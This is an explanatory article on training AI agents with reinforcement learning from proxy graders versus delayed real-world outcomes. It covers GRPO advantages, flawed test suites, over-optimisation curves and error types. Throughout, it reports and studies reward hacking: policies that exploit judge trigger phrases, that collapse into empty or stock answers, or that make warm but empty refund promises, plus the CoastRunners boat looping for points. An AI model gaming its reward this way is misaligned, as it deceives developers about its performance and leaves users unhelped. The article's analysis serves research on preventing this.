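# Training AI agents on proxy graders and on delayed real-world outcomes

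## Where does an agent's reward come from, and what separates a grader from an outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a number called the reward that rates the attempt, and adjusts itself so that attempts like the highly rated ones become more common. Developers of large language models apply this method after the model has learned to predict text. They use it to train agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by searching records, running code or sending messages.

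In chess, the rules supply the reward, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. Most of the work people want from an agent has no such rule, so the developer has to choose a source for the reward. One option is a grader, an automatic procedure that scores an attempt, such as a suite of software tests or a second language model acting as judge. The alternative is a real-world outcome, an event or quantity that follows from the agent's work and that someone records outside the training system. A grader returns its score within seconds but is sometimes wrong, while an outcome can take hours, weeks or months to arrive and usually depends on much besides the agent's work.

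An online shop could reward its customer-support agent with a model judge's immediate score or with the user's rating a few minutes later. It could also wait to see whether the ticket (the file opened for each request) stays closed for 14 days, or whether the customer is still buying from the shop a year later. A manager might defend any of these as a measure of good support, but the arithmetic of training explains why they would probably produce rather different agents.

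### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because at each step it assigns a probability to each possible next action. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. The policy's choices are partly random, so two rollouts of the same task differ, and training uses those differences.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on teaching a language model mathematics, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of the training loop that much later work uses. The training program draws a batch of tasks, and the policy produces a group of rollouts for each one. A reward function scores every rollout, and an update shifts the policy's probabilities towards the rollouts that scored better. The program then repeats these steps with the updated policy. The older standard method also trained a second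 network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to score. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score as the estimate.

For a task *x* with *G* rollouts *y*₁ to *y*<sub>G</sub>, and with *r*ᵢ as the reward of rollout *i*, the core of the update is:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

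Here θ is the policy's parameters, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout *i*. The term with ∇ is the change in parameters that would make that rollout more likely. *A*ᵢ is the advantage, the rollout's score minus the group mean. The update makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Working versions also limit how much one update can change the policy.

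Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The policy produces four rollouts in a test copy of the shop's systems, and a judge that reads only the conversation scores each from 0 to 1. The right-hand columns show what the company's records would have contained two weeks later if a real customer had received each reply. All the numbers are invented.

| Rollout | Judge's score | Advantage | Ticket still closed after 14 days | Advantage |
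|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the duplicate charge, refunds it, replies curtly | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Apologises warmly, promises a refund, never issues it | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Hands the case to an employee, who refunds the charge | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Asks three times for the order number until the customer gives up | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.25 |

The judge's scores average 0.5. The warm but empty promise scores furthest above that average, so this update makes the policy more likely to make such promises. An update on the closed-ticket record, which averages 0.75, would instead strongly reduce the probability of the same promise.

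Advantages depend only on reward differences within a group, so if the judge had given all four rollouts 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change. Every word and action in a rollout also gets the same advantage, so the curt tone of the first reply is reinforced along with the refund. Shao and colleagues tested a variant with a separate reward for each reasoning step, because a single score at the end may provide too little training signal on complex problems.

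The original method also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that division because it gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Subtracting the mean is also flawed when groups are small, as they usually are. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives eight rollouts as a typical number. Suppose the policy solves a task one time in ten, and a group of four contains one success. The group mean is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75, but it would get 0.9 if the policy's true success rate were subtracted instead. The group mean is correct on average across all groups, but about two-thirds of groups contain no success and provide no training signal. In the rest,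 the mean is too high, so rare successes on hard tasks get less credit than they should.

A judge can score four replies to the same message, but a live customer receives only one. A company that trains on closed tickets therefore has to compare each reply with replies to similar requests from other customers, so differences between the customers affect the advantage.

### Target, recorded outcome and reward

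In the fourth rollout in the table, the customer gave up without a refund and the ticket stayed closed, so a reward from the 14-day record would make the agent's behaviour more likely, even though the company wanted her problem solved. Solving her problem is the target, which is what the developer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anything measures it. The recorded outcome is the entry in the ticket system. The reward is the number used in the update, which may be the recorded outcome, a judge's score or some mixture.

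Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. A ground-truth reward defines the intended behaviour exactly, and a proxy reward stands in for the ground-truth reward during training. Training raises the expected proxy reward on the assumption that the ground-truth reward will rise too. They count even the rewards the field calls "verifiable" as proxies. Unit tests, short programs that check whether code returns the expected results, never cover everything the code might do. Checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer.

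When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, developers often penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. Liu and colleagues drop this penalty for rule-based checkers, arguing that a fixed rule doesn't raise the same concern. A rule does apply the same criteria to familiar and unfamiliar text, but an incomplete test suite passes some wrong programs from the start, and a policy can learn to write more of them. Training can then reach over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while performance on the intended target falls.

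The damage a wrong score does depends on the policy as well as the grader. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy with exact gradients, that a wrong score has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever produces the output it scores. They also found that some errors help. If a policy is much likelier to produce a mediocre answer than an excellent one, a moderate reward for the mediocre answer can keep the policy producing it for a very long time, and a grader that wrongly gives that answer a low score lets the policy move away from it. In the shop example, the judge's mistake matters because the policy already makes empty promises in one in four rollouts.

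Companies that sell support agents have had to distinguish the result they record from the result they want, because their customers pay according to what is recorded. Intercom, a customer-service software firm, sells an agent called Fin. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* points out that a customer who leaves in frustration still counts towards the "deflection rate", and that one who leaves after a vague answer counts towards "containment". Intercom prefers to measure resolution, which it presents as the problem actually being solved. Yet its *Autonomous Resolution* divides resolutions into "hard" ones, where the customer confirms that the issue is over, and "soft" ones, where the customer leaves without asking for more help, which would include the customer who gave up over her order number.

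*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO on 4,270 past conversations to train a support agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme. The reward came from a grader that checked the factual claims in each answer against the documents and records the agent had retrieved, and also checked how many verified claims from the human operator's reply the answer covered. One version of the agent earned additional reward for matching templates of how operators answer. A judge calibrated against human annotations rated this version higher in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The researchers then tested both versions on real customers, about 3,800 each, in a nine-day randomised trial. The template-matching version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version.

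So the higher-rated agent did worse on the recorded outcome. But the judge assessed only conformity to the templates. In offline tests, 23.5% of the template-matching agent's text answers contained unsupported or rule-breaking statements, compared with 8.6% of the other agent's. A judge that assessed more than conformity might have ranked the two correctly.

Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contact as well as closed conversations, since "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In a later eight-day test against the company's old scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. If the new agent had just worn customers down, more of them would probably have come back, though some may have given up for good. The researchers used these outcomes to choose between finished agents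 but did not include them in the reward.

### Six signals on four scales

The four properties of a signal that matter most for training are how long it takes to arrive, how often it arrives, what it costs, and how close it is to the target. The positions below are rough and vary by product.

| Signal | Delay | Frequency | Cost of one score | Closeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Every rollout | Very low once the tests exist | High for what the tests cover, none for the rest |
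| Learned reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) | Seconds or less | Every rollout | Very low, after a large bill for human labels | Moderate, and lower on unfamiliar text |
| Model judge | Seconds | Every rollout | One or more calls to a model | Depends on its instructions and on what it can see |
| User reactions, such as ratings | Seconds to days | Only when users respond | Low, but requires live users | Captures how the user felt at that moment |
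| Resolved events, such as a ticket staying closed or a forecast coming true | Days to months | Once per case | The wait, plus the cost of any failures | Often high, with loopholes |
| Quarterly profit | Three months or more | Four times a year for the whole firm | The running of a business | High for the owners, but hard to trace to any one action |

Rewards that are closer to the target outcome tend to arrive later, so training often requires a choice between a fast reward and a close one. There are exceptions in both directions. Unit tests for a small, well-specified piece of code can be both fast and very close to the target. A user's rating comes from a real person but may still be weak evidence of whether a refund arrived, and such ratings have other problems too.

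Quarterly profit may be exactly what the owners want, but one figure combines the effects of thousands of conversations with those of prices, competitors and the weather, so it gives almost no information about whether a particular reply was good. How close a reward is to what the owners want therefore depends on both its bias and its noise. Averaging a judge's scores over many gradings of the same rollout would remove the noise but leave the bias. A judge that overrates warm apologies does so every time, so its error is bias. A customer who leaves the shop because she has moved abroad adds noise to the one-year signal, but that noise averages out over enough customers. Graders' errors are mostly bias, while errors in outcomes are mostly noise, though outcomes can be biased too. A ticket that stays closed because the customer gave up looks like a success, and averaging over more tickets doesn't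 remove that error.

### Sparse rewards and delayed rewards

Sparse rewards and delayed rewards are different problems, though people often speak of them as one. A program that wins a game after 300 moves receives a single reward for all of them, so the reward is sparse, but it arrives within minutes. A shop that learns each day's sales a month late receives a frequent signal with a long delay.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lists the two as separate obstacles to credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward. It describes a delayed reward as one that comes long after the action that determined it, so that the action's influence appears weak. Work on games usually measures this delay in steps, so the first move of the 300 is far from its reward even if the game lasts two minutes. For an agent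 whose reward depends on a ticket or a sale, calendar time also matters.

More computing can help with a sparse reward but not with a delayed one. A developer with a sparse reward in a simulator can run ten thousand games at once, and some will end in a win. This works only if the agent has some chance of success. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has nothing to improve on if a policy never samples a correct answer. When the reward depends on what happens over 14 days, the developer has to wait, however much computing is available. By then the policy may have changed, and the result would apply to an agent that nobody runs any more.

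The four candidate rewards for the support agent differ in how delayed and how sparse they are. The judge's score is prompt and comes with every rollout. Ratings are prompt but sparse, since many users never leave one. The 14-day record is delayed but not especially sparse, because every ticket eventually has a result. Whether the customer stays for a year is both delayed and sparse, because it gives only one result per customer, which may have to be shared among twenty conversations.

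### Why the question has come up now

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was due to host a workshop on reinforcement learning from "world feedback" on 10 July 2026. The workshop's abstract, ICML's *RLxF*, argues that relying only on human ratings limits how far training can scale, how objective it can be and which tasks it can cover. It calls for researchers to use signals from physical, digital, economic and social systems that reflect the consequences of an agent's actions, such as energy use, response time, health indicators, economic return and market responses. The RLxF workshop (2026) site states the goal as making such feedback a first-class learning signal "alongside or beyond human feedback". The *Call for Papers* (2026) asks for ways to combine world feedback with human and synthetic signals under noise, delay or partial observability, and for simulators that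 could stand in for world feedback.

The category includes more than delayed outcomes. A computer can measure response time in milliseconds on every rollout, and response time has little in common with economic return except that no human rates either. The organisers also call these signals objective, which describes how they are recorded better than what they mean. Two auditors would agree that a ticket is closed but could still disagree about whether anyone had helped the customer. A workshop programme is evidence of interest in the approach, but it provides little evidence about whether the approach works.

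Some companies are already using real outcomes in training, ahead of the research. In March 2026 Intercom replaced the main model behind Fin, its customer service agent, with its own model, Apex. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Intercom built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes" and charges clients $0.99 for each resolved interaction. By Intercom's own figures, the resolution rate is 73.1% with Apex, against 71.1% with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5. In Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), its chief executive writes that one large gaming client's rate went from 68% to 75% overnight. Neither account explains how an outcome became a reward, or whether a customer who stopped writing counted as a success during training.

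## How far does real quality follow a grader's score as training goes on?

Graders make mistakes even before a policy trains against them. Software tests are useful for measuring these mistakes because engineers can read a rejected program and decide whether the rejection was correct. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench, a larger collection of resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The patch passes if it satisfies tests the model never sees. Developers use the benchmark to compare finished models, but they also use the same kind of tests as rewards in training.

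OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

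OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a review assisted by AI agents put the figure at 27.4%. Some tests were again too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

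METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for patches that passed the tests but shouldn't have. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

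The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to not fixing the bug at all. Passing a patch that works but is clumsy is a grading error only if the target is code that a project would adopt, rather than just code that works. A grader's error rate is therefore undefined until someone specifies the target. METR also notes that, unlike human contributors, the models it tested, the latest from 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

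METR's maintainers also reviewed some rejected patches from 27 tasks and found a wrong rejection in only one task. The contrast with OpenAI's audit probably comes from the choice of tasks, since faulty tests should be most common where strong models keep failing. A test suite that would reject some good patches can also still accept the good patch that a particular model wrote.

Other graders make different kinds of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic rewards. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language model judges have approved an answer that was just a colon.

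### Random errors weaken the signal

For a grader that only passes or fails a rollout, the effect of random errors has a simple formula. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong rollouts that pass, and *m* the false-negative rate, the share of correct rollouts that fail. Write *r*\* for the true result (1 if the rollout is correct, 0 if not) and *r* for the grader's score. A correct rollout passes with probability 1 − *m* and a wrong one with probability *f*, so

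$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1 - f - m)\,r^*$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to analyse training with faulty graders. Every rollout receives the constant *f*, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true advantage multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*.

With *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, that factor is 0.7. If the policy solves a task one time in ten, then out of 100 rollouts, 8 of the 10 correct ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because the average score is 0.17, which gives a correct rollout an expected advantage of 0.63 and a wrong one −0.07. With a perfect grader, these would be 0.9 and −0.1, so the grader's errors shrink both advantages by 30%.

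If *f* and *m* add up to 1, correct and wrong rollouts pass equally often and the policy learns nothing. If they add up to more than 1, training makes the policy worse. Versions of GRPO that also divide by the standard deviation of the scores lose a little more of the training signal. In the example, random errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38, so the signal falls to 56% of its strength without errors, instead of 70%.

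Experiments support the formula up to a point. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula gives a factor of 0.4 and so predicts only slower learning. The formula also treats false positives and false negatives as interchangeable, but Rad and colleagues found that they have different effects. They held the factor at 0.3 in training on code and varied the mix of errors. The policy scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

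The formula also requires that the chance of an error depend only on whether the rollout is correct. A test suite's errors are bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. They can still meet this condition and act like noise in training if the misgraded answers have nothing in common, because the policy then has no pattern to learn. The formula fails when the wrongly accepted answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

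### When the false positives have something in common

Suppose the support agent's judge has the same error rates as before, but also passes every reply that contains the phrase "I have escalated this". The agent solves half of its requests, and the phrase appears in 1% of its replies, whether or not they solve the request. An audit would find a false-positive rate of 10.9% instead of 10%, a difference too small to cause concern. Yet a reply with the phrase has an expected advantage of about 0.54, compared with about 0.34 for an ordinary reply that solves the problem. Training therefore reinforces using the phrase more strongly than solving the problem. Once every reply contains the phrase, every reply passes, so the false-positive rate *f* is 1 and the false-negative rate *m* is 0. Then 1 − *f* − *m* is zero, and the judge's scores can no longer help improve the agent's work.

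Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained two small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and then added one kind of error at a time to that grader. The accuracy figures in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiment. They report 85.6% accuracy with the perfect grader.

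| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | Slower learning, while the policy abandons the format |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right number | Rises, then stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
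| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The grader treated "Certainly" and "python" the same way, but the two words had different effects on how the policies answered. A policy that opened with "Certainly!" did the arithmetic much as before, and its accuracy stalled because nearly every rollout now earned the reward. A policy rewarded for "python" began to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and then made up a number as the output. Each update reinforced that way of answering at the expense of real arithmetic.

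Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how much better rollouts score with the trigger word than without it, and by how often the untrained policy produces the word. Gupta and Joshi report that the drop in accuracy follows the product of these two quantities, and that a trigger that worked only half the time did not become common.

A grader's total number of errors poorly predicted what happened to true accuracy during training. In one comparison, true accuracy levelled off when the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but collapsed when it accepted them on one side only, even though the one-sided grader made strictly fewer mistakes. This is presumably because the two-sided grader still rewarded the policy for aiming at the right answer.

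These were planted errors in simple arithmetic, but graders whose flaws were not planted have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Zhao and colleagues trained against a language-model judge that gave too much credit for the opening words of an answer. By the end, 94% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained ten copies of a policy against a pass-or-fail judge on mathematics problems, and within about 170 steps five had collapsed, mostly into submitting empty answers. Because only half of the copies collapsed, chance seems to play a large part in whether a policy finds the weakness.

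Unit tests look more robust here, at least when the policy can't alter them. Zhang and colleagues trained on incomplete tests, which made the training reward 8.4 points too high. But accuracy on a stricter held-out check hardly changed, probably because the wrong programs that passed had little in common.

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge as the source of reward. They trained four models and averaged each one's scores over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 25.2% and reached 41.1% with the checker but only 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B started at 12.6%, rose to 15.9% with the checker and fell to 8.7% with the judge.

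They also found a case where false negatives seem to have done lasting harm. Their artificial grader passed 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The factor 1 − *f* − *m* is positive for both groups of formats, yet the model fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. It reached about 31% when training corrected for the known error rates, so the task was learnable. Egashira and colleagues saw only a delay when their grader rejected a common format, but their sums were easier and their grader made no false positives in that run. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

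### Over-optimisation as a curve

Research has only recently focused on pass/fail graders. The classic measurements of over-optimisation used learned reward models, which give scores on a continuous scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises such a score. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

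They needed a measure of how far a policy had moved, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the initial one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 units called nats. The formulas use the square root of the divergence, *d*. In the reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

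Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-*n* leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve for each:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

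The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast real quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. This point corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, which is reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score is 1.00 at *d* = 1 and reaches its maximum of 1.79 at *d* = 4.5, a divergence of 20 nats. By *d* = 8 it has dropped to 1.35, and near *d* = 12 the policy is no better than before training. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

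The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known fault near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

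Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error alone would do. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If *X* is the gold score and *Z* the noise, a policy that raises the proxy score by one point can expect a gold gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The share never becomes negative, so this kind of noise can waste effort but can't make the gold score fall, just as random errors in a pass/fail grader shrink the advantage without reversing it. The measured gold scores did fall, so the proxies must have had other kinds of errors, such as high scores for answers that were rare until the policy moved towards them.

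The gold model was itself a network that only approximated the human preferences it was trained on, and the policies were GPT-3-generation models. The constants are therefore of little use today, but the rise and fall in the gold score has held up better. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

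A reward model knows about human preferences only through the comparisons in its training data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, and that fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped at all, but they found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

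$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument starts from a fact about random draws. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean by about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations. A policy with a divergence budget of *K* can at most do about as well as picking the best of e<sup>*K*</sup> answers, which gives the √*K* part. But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and about any other answer the data contain no information. However large the budget, nobody can use the data to pick the best of more than 2*M* answers. The full bound, with σ as the standard deviation of true quality, is

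$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. It stands for how well comparisons made on one request carry over to others.

The developer should therefore let the divergence budget grow with log(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With *p* = 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats, and ten million support 12.2. This hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 27%.

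The theory also suggests that the downturn is avoidable. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true quality given the data, so an answer with no relevant data gets the average score. For that proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward under any policy, so one can't rise while the other falls. A trained network doesn't guarantee this, because it may give a high score to an answer unlike any in its training data.

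The researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then measured the best gold score each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. This is good evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies showed a significant difference between the two. The trend was much the same in a test with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model.

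Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, without using human preferences or training any policies. This is closer to best-of-*n* than to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement, so a budget derived from *M* may not transfer to it directly. The developer would also need a value for *p*, which is hard to measure. The practical lesson is only that a developer who plans to train longer against a reward model should expect to need many more comparisons, and shouldn't expect them to raise the ceiling much.

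### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Gao's curves describe the total effect of a proxy's errors. Shang and colleagues sort single errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. In their simplified policy, each possible answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. If the answers share no features, the logit of an answer *y* changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

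where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability, *r*(*y*) its reward and r̄ the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground quickly if it scores above the average and the policy already produces it often.

Their example has an excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and a set of bad ones with −1. Suppose the untrained policy gives the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and the bad ones 79%, for an average reward of −0.62. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The mediocre answer's logit therefore grows about 17 times faster, even though the rewards are exactly right. As the policy gives the mediocre answer more often, the average reward climbs towards 0.8. The excellent answer then has only a small advantage and a tiny probability, so learning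 almost stops.

If the grader instead mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average score drops to −0.98. The mediocre answer no longer gains probability, and only the excellent answer has a positive advantage, so the policy shifts directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

The same wrong score can help one policy and hurt another. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can help a policy that sometimes produces an excellent one, because it keeps training from stalling on the mediocre answer. If the policy already produces excellent answers often, training wouldn't stall there anyway. If it never produces them, the error trains it away from the best answer it can give. In customer support, for example, too low a score for "I have passed this to a colleague" would help an agent that sometimes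 solves such problems itself but hurt one that can't.

In their analysis, a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never gives that answer. It also has little effect if it is still below the policy's current average, because the policy moves away from the answer anyway, which is harmless unless the answer was one of the best. Harmful errors include the familiar case of a top score for a bad answer and the less obvious case of a middling score for a bad but common answer. The middling score may never lead to outright reward hacking, but it can stall the policy just as the mediocre answer did.

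The claim about rare answers seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiments, in which a rare trigger word could ruin a policy. Most of this conflict is resolved because the proof holds only if wrongly scored answers are rare enough at the start of training, and the threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one.

Shang and colleagues tested the theory on partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only when the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the half-point reward could leave the model following only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the instructions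 were similarly difficult, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the half-point reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward will work.

### What a grader's accuracy can and can't tell a developer

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality. Accuracy correlated only weakly with improvement in true quality. They then tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistaken ranking as an error if the worse answers score below the policy's current average. This version usually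 predicted improvement better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

A grader's accuracy seems to predict training results better among graders of the same kind, whose weaknesses are probably alike, than across different kinds. Egashira and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues compared language-model judges for mathematics and found that more accurate judges tended to produce better policies. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who compared judges with rule-based checkers. The judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave worse results in training, because the policy found ways to exploit them.

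A fixed set of answers also goes out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible. Assuming a false-negative rate of 10%, the factor 1 − *f* − *m* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. That comparison used separate models, and nobody seems to have tracked the same decline within a single training run. If it does happen there, the grader would lose most of its value as the policy improved.

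To find out whether a grader is safe to train on, a developer therefore needs to look at the policy's own answers repeatedly during training. Checking a sample of passed rollouts with a slower and better method will show whether the false positives have begun to look alike. Before training starts, it also helps to test the grader on a few degenerate answers, such as an empty reply or a stock opening phrase, because several of the collapsed policies ended up producing those.

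## What habits does training on flawed graders leave in a model?

Over-optimisation curves show how well a model does the task it trains on, but not how it behaves elsewhere. In 2016 OpenAI described an early example of a flawed reward, involving an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets, and the agent learned to drive in an endless loop, crashing into targets and never finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that doesn't serve the developer's purpose. The example couldn't show how the agent would behave elsewhere, because the agent could act only within the game.

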